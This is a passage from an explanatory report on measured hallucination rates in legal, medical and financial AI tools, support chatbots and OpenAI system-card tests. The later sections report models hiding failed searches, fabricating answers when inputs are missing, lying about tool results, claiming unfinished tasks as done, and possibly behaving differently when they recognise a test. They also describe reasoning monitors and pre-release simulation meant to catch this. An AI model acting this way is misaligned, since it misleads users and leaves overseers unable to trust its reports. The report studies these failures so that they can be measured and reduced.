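Some wrong numbers came from misreading the scale, for example "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised Llama's accuracy from 37% to 58%. Others came from correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. One report described a fund that had bought 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. Claude and GPT-4.1 gave the fund's investment as 90% of the price, or $55.9 million. The correct figure was $20.2 million, because a mortgage covered much of the price. Neither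 model invented its inputs, and checking only the multiplication would not reveal the error.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that even the best models failed on 10% to 20% of the most complex calculations. The main test contained only ten of these, so that is one or two mistakes. The test may also be too easy overall, because the researchers kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed it was recoverable. This favours those three models. But their error rates were similar, at 5% to 10%, on a separate set of 300 figures checked by human experts.

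Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, gave 17 models 7,500 questions about company filings, along with the relevant passages, and asked for written answers instead of single numbers. A third of the questions needed one passage, a third compared companies, and a third followed one company over several years. Three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, judged the answers. An answer counted as incomplete if it lacked key information but contained no error, and as wrong if it contained a factual error or a contradiction.

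| | One passage: incomplete | One passage: wrong | Comparing companies: incomplete | Comparing companies: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 41% | 15% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 15% | 38% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 17% | 42% | 37% |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 25% | 18% | 22% | 60% |
| Human experts | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The paper mainly measures the share of fully correct answers, and GPT-5 scored only 43% on questions about a single passage. Most of its other answers were incomplete rather than false, and 15% of its answers misstated the filing. The models were given the right passages for these questions. When four of the models had to rely on a search, the best score on any of the three tasks was 26%.

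On questions that compared companies or years, the models trained for finance made fewer numerical errors than general open models but hallucinated more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this training taught them typical financial patterns, which they used to fill gaps. In one example from the paper, a model failed to find a company's current assets and liabilities in the balance sheet and made up the ratio between them for two years. The invented ratio moved in the opposite direction from the real one. The paper's counts of each error type are probably too high, because an error type counted if any one of the three judges named it.

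### Words from the source with the wrong speaker, status or date

Many errors found in these studies repeat something that is in the source. According to an answer Magesh and colleagues got from Westlaw's tool, a court had recognised players' full ownership of what they created in the online game Second Life. The words come from the judgment, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force and cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down.

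Tools for medicine and finance make similar errors. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. In the *Fin-RATE* tests, one model found the right percentages for two years, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year.

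Professional documents contain many statements that are not their conclusions. A judgment sets out both sides' arguments and often the ruling that it overturns, a consultation includes ideas that the doctor rejects, and an annual report prints last year's figure beside this year's. A model can reproduce the words accurately and still be wrong about who said them, whether they still apply or which period they describe. These errors are hard to catch because a lawyer who follows the link to the source and searches for the phrase will find it. Godbole and Jia found that automatic judges often miss them too.

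Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the answer first, then adds citations but leaves out cases that its database marks as overruled. That would make the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check, because users couldn't see which case they came from.

Omissions, which leave nothing in the note to check, outnumber hallucinations in both of the large studies of clinical notes. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026), models that wrote longer notes omitted less, but longer notes also tended to contain more added errors, though these remained a small share of the total. Omissions are less of a problem when the scribe has a fixed list of details to record. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled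 AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that could also see the medicines got 46 of 2,160 details wrong. Only 10 of these errors were omissions, and the other 36 were incorrect entries, such as a wrong drug strength or a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies.

The legal studies reveal much less about omissions. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if it addressed only part of the question, and Das and colleagues' hallucination rates cover only the claims in an answer. A tool could pass both tests if it stated a rule accurately but left out the exception that decided the client's case.

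## How often do support chatbots give users invented answers?

Customers who ask a support chatbot about a fee or a deadline usually rely on it to find out, whereas lawyers and doctors can check a tool's output against the case or the patient before they act on it. Few companies publish how often their chatbots invent answers, and the published rates vary widely. Human reviewers found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the answers from one bank's support agent. A field test of a Korean financial chatbot, which used a broader definition, implies that about 22% of its responses were hallucinations.

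Most of the other figures come from replaying old conversations and having a model judge the answers. Companies have also run live trials with tens of thousands of conversations, but these mainly measured whether customers still needed a human, which is weak evidence of whether the answers were true.

### Answers that people checked

The 22% figure comes from an appendix to the K-FinHallu paper. Cho and colleagues tested judges on planted errors and also analysed an internal field test of a financial chatbot already in service. Several of them work at KakaoBank, a Korean online bank, but they describe the chatbot's operator only as an industry partner.

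Assessors read 2,265 of the chatbot's responses and flagged 960 as errors. These included answers that needed trimming, answers based on outdated documents and poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot. The team then inspected 434 of the 960 errors in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimated hallucination rate is

(960 ÷ 2,265) × (224 ÷ 434) = 42.4% × 51.6% = 21.9%

This estimate assumes that the 434 inspected errors were typical of all 960, and that the 1,305 responses nobody flagged contained no hallucinations. The paper doesn't describe how the team chose the 434. If it chose them at random, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way. If it picked the most suspicious ones, the rate could be as low as 9.9%, which counts only the 224 confirmed hallucinations. If all 526 uninspected errors were also hallucinations, the rate would be 33.1%. Any hallucinations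 that the assessors missed would raise all of these figures.

The table applies the same calculation to each type of error, using the plain names from the refund example.

| Type | Confirmed cases | Estimated share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 82 | 8.0% |
| False acceptance | 65 | 6.3% |
| Contradiction | 45 | 4.4% |
| Irrelevant answer | 21 | 2.1% |
| False refusal | 11 | 1.1% |

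Of the 82 unsupported additions, 73 were invented details, and about half of the contradictions were wrong numbers. Without irrelevant answers and false refusals, which many researchers would not count as hallucinations, the estimate falls to 18.8%.

The chatbot did much worse than the two models that answered K-FinHallu's own questions. Contradictions, unsupported additions and irrelevant answers together affected an estimated 14.5% of its responses in the field test, compared with 3.5% of GPT-4o's answers and 5.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. One likely reason is that the researchers controlled which passages the two models received, while a live system has to find them. The paper doesn't name the chatbot's model, which may also have been weaker.

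The lowest rate comes from T-Tech, whose support agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. The agent can look up a customer's applications and search a small set of documents (about 47,000 tokens). *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-day trial that randomly assigned customers to different versions of the agent. Professional assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each of two versions and checked whether the documents and records available to the agent supported the facts in its answers, such as bonus amounts and deadlines.

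They found unsupported claims in 5.0% of answers from the version trained to imitate GPT-5.5's answers, and in 0.6% of answers from the version rewarded during training for claims that its own searches supported. Both versions started from the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The company deployed the second.

If the assessors reviewed one answer per conversation, 0.6% is about five answers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.5%. The agent's task is also easier than that of many chatbots, because it covers one subject in one language and can pass difficult cases to a person. The deployed version handled 17,745 conversations in a later eight-day test. Even at 0.6%, about 100 of them would have contained an unsupported claim.

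Invented facts were only a small part of the errors. In that later test, assessors found at least one error of any kind in 9.3% of the agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% for the bank's older bot, which followed a fixed decision tree and returned prewritten answers. A bot like that can't invent a policy, but it can return an answer that doesn't match the user's question.

Stoianov and colleagues also checked the bank's human operators. A checker based on GPT-5.2 split 2,760 of their replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each claim in the chatbot's documents and records. It found full support for only 75% of the claims, and 45% of the replies contained at least one claim or question that it couldn't justify. The operators scored far worse than the chatbot on this measure, but a manual review suggested that they had made mistakes in at most about 5% of the examples inspected.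 They could often see customer records that the chatbot couldn't, and about a third of the checker's flags were false alarms.

Two other services have published less precise figures from human checks. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trained a customer service model called OlaMind. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people annotated live dialogues every day after OlaMind's launch and found a hallucination rate below 10%. The actual rate could be much lower than that limit.

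The British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas from official guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, as scored by subject experts and automated tools. Many of the answers marked inaccurate were just incomplete, so the share with invented content is probably well below 10%. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists groundedness as one of six criteria the team assesses, separate from accuracy and completeness, but the article gives no score for it.

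Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced the release of the GOV.UK Chat assistant in the government's app in May. The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of users who ask such questions get a fully accurate answer, 9% get an answer with something wrong or missing, and 12% get no answer.

### Replayed conversations

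Developers can test a new version without exposing customers to it by running it on past conversations. A model usually judges the new answers.

The lowest rate from such a test comes from LinkedIn. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) replayed 100 support conversations several times each with four versions of a support agent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any factual claim in it lacked support in the retrieved help articles.

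| Version | Hallucinated | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Agent that decides when to search (ReAct) | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Agent that decides when to search (OpenAI tools) | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| LinkedIn's full system | below 0.1% | 87.8% |

The full system adds instructions to answer from the retrieved articles rather than from what the model learned in training. Software repeatedly rewrites these instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The live system used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a low score evidently doesn't require the newest model.

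The sample is too small to establish a rate below 0.1%. Even if the judge found no hallucinations in 100 independent answers, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 3%, because a 3% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). When there are no errors in n cases, a common shortcut for the upper limit is 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent answers with no errors. Rerunning the same 100 conversations adds some information, but much less than new conversations would, because a question that is easy on one run will probably be easy on the next.

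The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Its evaluations agreed with human labels 87% of the time, but that figure comes from a different set of 100 chats and covers the whole evaluation, including relevance and completeness, so it doesn't measure how many hallucinations the judge misses. The reported hallucination rate is too close to zero for false alarms to have inflated it, but missed errors could have lowered it. This risk is greater than usual because GPT-4.1 also supplied the scores that guided the rewriting of the instructions, so the rewriting could have favoured answers with errors that GPT-4.1 misses. The drop from about 5% is still large, and it didn't come just from leaving things out, because the full system's answers were also more complete.

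T-Tech's results depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Stoianov and colleagues replayed 500 conversations that the bank's old bot had failed to resolve, and had four models judge the same answers.

| Judge | Version that imitated GPT-5.5 | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

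All four judges preferred the deployed version, but its hallucination rate was 9.5% with the strictest judge and 1.5% with the most lenient. The judges all had the same instructions, so a company could lower its published rate by that much just by switching judges.

Even the lowest of these rates is above the 0.6% that human assessors found in live use. The replayed conversations were harder than average, because the old bot had already failed on them. The model judges also used a broader definition of hallucination, which included breaking the bank's rules for replies, for example by telling an invited friend how much the inviter would earn. GPT-5.5 flagged rule violations in 6.3% of the deployed version's answers. It flagged outside knowledge in only 0.8% of them and in 6.0% of the other version's answers. These outside-knowledge rates are close to the human assessors' 0.6% and 5.0%, though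 the assessors should also have counted some of what GPT-5.5 labelled as distortion.

On the same test, GPT-5.5, a strong general model not trained for the job, had a hallucination rate of 17.5%. It judged its own answers, which could have biased its score. Qwen3.6-27B, the open model behind both trained versions, had a rate of 68.6% before training. That is far higher than most published figures for recent models, probably because the conversations were hard and the bank had many rules that the model could break.

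Gao and colleagues made their replay test even harder by having human experts search past sessions for problems. The hallucination part of the resulting benchmark contains 1,000 sessions. In one case, a user asked why the "Gold Coins" section of an app had disappeared. An early version of OlaMind invented a system policy to explain it and promised that the workarounds it suggested would succeed.

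On these sessions, the hallucination rate was 16.5% for GPT-5.2, 20.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 34.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The best version of OlaMind scored 19.7%, compared with 23.7% for the model it was built on. ByteDance trained its own judge for this test, and the judge's verdicts matched human labels 82.6% of the time. Its error rate on those labelled examples, about 17%, was close to the hallucination rate it gave GPT-5.2. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often real customers receive invented answers, and small differences between models may come from the judge. OlaMind's score may also understate how often it hallucinates, because its training rewarded it for passing the same hallucination check.

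### Why customer outcomes don't reveal the rate

Before a company replaces its chatbot, it often runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version. These tests are the best evidence of how customers respond, but they usually don't measure hallucination, because somebody would have to check thousands of answers.

In LinkedIn's two-week test on live support traffic, the new system raised the share of product and technical questions resolved without a human from 33.7% to 42.7%. For customers who wanted to cancel, the share rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. The system also sent 68.8% of a labelled set of cases to the right human team, up from 38.2%. Wang and colleagues monitored customer satisfaction, moderation incidents and several other measures, and none got worse. They didn't report a live hallucination rate, so the rate below 0.1% comes from the 100 replayed conversations.

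A customer who believes an invented answer has no reason to ask for a human. If the refund chatbot tells her that she has 60 days to return a jacket when the limit is 30, she closes the chat satisfied and the company records a success. She learns the real limit on day 45, after the test has ended. T-Tech also measured the share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% with the old bot to 28.9% with the new agent. This helps check whether closed conversations were resolved, but it misses customers who discover the error after 48 hours.

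T-Tech's nine-day trial makes it possible to compare the two kinds of measurement directly.

| Version | Replay: flagged by GPT-5.5 | Live: unsupported claims, found by people | Live: closed without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16–18% | not reported | 85.2% |
| Deployed version | 8.6% | 0.6% | 84.4% |
| Version that imitated GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.0% | 82.2% |
| Version trained to match operators' style | 23.5% | not reported | 78.6% |

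The version that imitated GPT-5.5 made unsupported claims about eight times as often as the deployed one, but its closure rate was only 2 percentage points lower. GPT-5.5 closed the most conversations, despite a replay hallucination rate about twice that of the deployed version. The version with the highest hallucination rate closed the fewest, so the two measures aren't completely unrelated. But a manager who saw only the closure rates would have little idea which versions invented things.

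An early version of ByteDance's OlaMind hallucinated in 44% to 50% of the difficult replayed sessions, depending on the model it was built on. This was more often than those models did before ByteDance adapted them (24% to 45%). Despite this, when ByteDance tried the early version on live community support, the share of sessions that users marked as resolved rose by 11.8% compared with the existing system. The existing system's hallucination rate is unknown, so the early version may not have hallucinated more than the system it replaced.

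Satisfaction scores have the same weakness, because customers can rate only what they notice. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça, 2026) reports a live test at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. A new AI agent for questions about card delivery raised a customer recommendation score by 37 points. That is a large improvement in customers' experience, but it does not show how often the agent invented answers.

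### Hallucinations as a share of failures

ChatSee, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, publicised a different kind of figure in a July 2026 press release, *New Research Finds Enterprise AI Failures Are Shifting Beyond Hallucinations*. According to the company's home page, *AI Runtime Feedback for Enterprise AI Systems*, hallucination accounts for under 10% of more than 10,000 failures it observed at companies in over ten industries.

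The figure of under 10% is a share of failures, not of all conversations, so it doesn't give the hallucination rate unless we also know how many conversations fail. If 2% of a chatbot's conversations fail and a tenth of those failures are hallucinations, 0.2% of conversations contain one. If 40% fail, 4% do. The share can also fall while hallucinations become more common, as long as other failures increase faster.

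By comparison, 52% of the Korean chatbot's inspected errors were hallucinations. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a failure. ChatSee's categories include badly formatted data, shifts in tone and tasks that stall because two agents are waiting for each other. Many of these can happen only in systems that carry out tasks, while the Korean assessors were reading a chatbot's answers. Software can also detect badly formatted data far more easily than a plausible but invented fee, so automatic monitoring may undercount hallucinations. ChatSee also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because its product monitors many other kinds of failure.

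### Invented policies and who pays for them

In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which a tribunal member in British Columbia called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline liable in February 2024.

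The conversation in this case took place in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older kind that returned prewritten text. People often cite the case as an example of a language model hallucinating. The type of chatbot made no difference to liability.

A language model invented the answer in the case of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In April 2025, a fault began logging out users who switched between computers. When some of them asked why, the company's AI support agent replied that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy and let users work on any number of machines. Some users said they were cancelling before a co-founder explained publicly that the agent had made a mistake.

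Both chatbots did more damage than they would have by admitting they didn't know. Moffatt bought a ticket on terms that didn't exist, and Cursor lost customers over an invented restriction. The customers had good reason to believe these answers because they came through official support channels.

The Canadian tribunal that decided Moffatt handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But PYMNTS treats the ruling as the point when companies' legal exposure became clear, and reported in July 2026 that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses bear the cost of answers their chatbots invent.

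## What do developers' measurements on real conversations show?

The developer of a popular model can sample from millions of conversations, far more than the perhaps few thousand answers that a company running a support chatbot can check. OpenAI publishes some results from ChatGPT conversations in its system cards, which describe each new model's safety tests. In August 2025, the most accurate of the four models it tested on typical ChatGPT prompts made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses. The 2026 cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra instead use conversations in which users had reported errors, so their results show whether a new model is better than the last one, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary use.

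Both kinds of test measure factuality, not faithfulness. A grading model searches the web to check whether each claim is true, and doesn't compare the claim with any supplied document.

### Typical ChatGPT prompts in 2025

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The grader extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI published these results in a chart:

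| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The model gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. Responses with a major error were 78% less common with gpt-5-thinking than with o3, even though it made almost as many correct claims. They were 44% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, but some of that reduction may have come from gpt-5-main making fewer claims.

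The share of responses with an error is usually much higher than the share of claims that are wrong, but here the two are close because the response rate leaves out minor errors. Gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, based on the figures in the table. If 4.5% of those were wrong and errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. If errors cluster in certain responses, the figure would be lower, but probably still well above 4.8%.

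OpenAI had people assess some of the extracted claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When the company inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors. The sample probably contained far more suspicious claims than usual, because 25% disagreement is too high for claims chosen at random. If the grader flags 4.5% of claims and people find fewer errors than it does, the two can disagree on at most 9%. The card doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the published rates for its mistakes.

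Many companies use OpenAI's models through its API without browsing, so OpenAI also tested the models with browsing off. It used public test prompts that ask for biographies or for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. The model o3 then listed the claims in each response and checked them online in batches of ten. By this count, o3's own responses contained more than five times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking's, whether or not the models could browse while answering. The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of those questions wrongly and o3 46%.

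### The rates in the GPT-5.2 card

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The company concluded that the Thinking version of GPT-5.2 was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The website Aigazine gives these figures from the card, apparently for tests with browsing on:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
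|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the August and December cards, the claim rate for GPT-5 Thinking (called gpt-5-thinking in August) fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it split responses into claims. The model itself may also have changed, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, but that alone could hardly have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions unless its responses became much longer. Rates are therefore comparable within a card but not between cards. Comparing GPT-5's 4.8% in August with GPT-5.2's 5.8% in December would wrongly suggest that the newer model made more errors.

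Even the December rates may be lower than those ordinary users experienced. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on a set of real ChatGPT queries. It ran both models at maximum reasoning effort with search turned on. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable, gives higher error rates without browsing: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The post doesn't specify the unit, but these are probably shares of responses. If so, turning browsing off nearly doubled GPT-5.2's error rate.

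OpenAI also sorted the December prompts by subject. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These rates are almost certainly shares of claims, since the model's overall hallucination rate per response was several times higher. They therefore can't be compared directly with the rates for the commercial legal tools of 2024, which were shares of answers.

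### Conversations in which users reported errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports hallucinations only on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The new model answers the same prompts, and the grader checks its responses. Because earlier models often failed on these prompts, a few thousand of them can be enough to detect a difference between two models, where far more ordinary prompts would be needed.

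This selection also means the results can't be used as error rates in production. Suppose users flag one conversation in a thousand and a new model makes an error in 40% of those. Its error rate on the other 999 could be 1% or 10%. Users also flag only the errors they notice.

Testing models on questions that an older model got wrong can also favour the newer model. If two models are equally accurate but tend to fail on different questions, the second will look better on a test made from the first model's failures. OpenAI takes its examples from users of "prior models" but doesn't say which models these are, so the size of this effect is unclear.

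By this measure, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure probably means that 23% fewer claims were wrong. A literal 23% increase in correct claims would be impossible if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because GPT-5.5's share would then exceed 100%.

OpenAI attributes the gap between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If the older model made ten claims per response, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of its responses would contain at least one error. If the newer model's claims were 23% less likely to be wrong but it made a quarter more of them, the share would still be about 39%, although users would get more correct information per response.

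OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers a faster version and adds two more sets of prompts, one of ordinary conversations that involve many facts and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant did better than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, particularly on the professional questions. OpenAI warns that none of the three sets reflects how often errors occur in production.

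OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) adds a second measure to the test: whether the new model repeats the error that the user reported. If a user reported a wrong release date for a film, and the new model gets the date right but names the wrong director, its response contains an error but not the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, repeated reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer errors overall. This is roughly what one would expect if new models often replace an old error with a different one. OpenAI also found that larger models tend to be more accurate on this test.

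The next model, GPT-6 Astra, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The difference was largest at the lowest reasoning settings, which matters for support chatbots because customers expect quick replies. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production.

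### When the search tool or the image is missing

When a search fails, a model should tell the user, but it may instead answer from memory as if the search had worked. OpenAI tests for this by asking a model questions that require browsing and making the browsing tool fail. In August 2025, o3 responded deceptively in 61% of such cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. In December, the rate was 9.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

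The Astra card includes a simple test in which the search tool is unavailable and the grader checks whether the model's final message discloses this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products include to prevent this behaviour, so failures should be rarer in ChatGPT. A company that builds its own chatbot on the model would have to write similar instructions.

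A related test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with the charts removed. Any answer is then a fabrication, as with the probe questions about missing contract terms. In August, o3 failed on 87% of these questions and gpt-5-thinking on 9%. The December card divides the questions by how strictly they specify the form of the answer.

| Form of the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
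|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| More flexible | 34.1% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1, even though it made fewer factual errors on ordinary prompts. OpenAI attributes part of the decline to the strict questions, on which the model followed the required format instead of abstaining. The same conflict can arise when a company's software extracts data from documents. If the software tells a model to return only a number for the refund period, the model can't report that the policy doesn't contain one without breaking the format. But GPT-5.2 also invented answers to more than half of the flexible questions, so the strict format explains only part of its failures.

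### Forecasting errors by replaying conversations

OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate production rates before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
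2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labels each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies in each category is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the same grader labels replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

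LinkedIn and T-Tech also replayed old conversations to test their support agents. The advantage of OpenAI's method is its last step, which shows how far the replayed rates are from the real ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others cover ways of misleading the user. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its real rates.

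OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The error is the larger of the forecast and the real rate divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Some forecasts were much worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

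The table shows the categories closest to hallucination, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the real rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 real rate | GPT-5.2 real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
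| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Misrepresenting completion | Claiming to have done the task or answered the question when it hasn't | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |

For three of these four categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast than the simulation. In the fourth, lying about tools, the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. For fabricated facts, the researchers at first entered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the simulation look better than the no-change assumption. Across all 20 categories, the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming no change, but it did better in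 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it is most useful as a warning that a behaviour is about to get much worse.

In real conversations, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 0.32% of replies, or about one in 310. This rate counts only fabrications that are visible in the model's reasoning, so it isn't the model's hallucination rate. Suppose a chatbot promises a customer a prepaid label that the refund policy doesn't mention. The reply counts if the reasoning includes "the policy has nothing about labels, but I'll offer one", but not if the reasoning contains no doubt about the label, even though the customer receives the same invented promise. By this measure, GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 0.27% of replies, whereas 5.8% of its responses in the December test contained a major factual error. The two tests used different prompts and settings, but the size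 of the gap suggests that most factual errors don't show up in the model's reasoning.

Even the narrow count has problems. The GPT-5.5 simulation predicted more fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that the software that removes personal details from conversations caused false alarms. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI acknowledges that the grader is less precise for this category than for others. It also forecasts 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. That change is far smaller than the forecasts' typical error, so OpenAI compares simulations of both models, hoping that their shared errors cancel out. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

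Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave it to some users in an A/B test and ran monitors on its reasoning. The monitors flagged 1.6% of its traffic as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes invented facts and citations, misreported tool results, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. OpenAI doesn't give separate rates for each.

Models have trouble distinguishing tests that use real conversations from ordinary use. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a customer. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests. Recognition could also affect results from tests built from templated leases and invented names, although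 the researchers did not examine those.

### The conversations that OpenAI excluded

The ChatGPT simulations used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff, and the API, which other companies use to build their own products. They also excluded all conversations with attached files, because the software couldn't process them.

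These exclusions remove much of the use that matters for document analysis and customer support. An employee who asks about a contract will often attach it, and may well be using the Enterprise version. A shop's support chatbot normally reaches the model through the API, with the shop's own instructions and help pages in the context. The 0.32% figure for fabricated facts excludes all of these conversations. It does include people who paste a document into the chat, but the study doesn't report their results separately.

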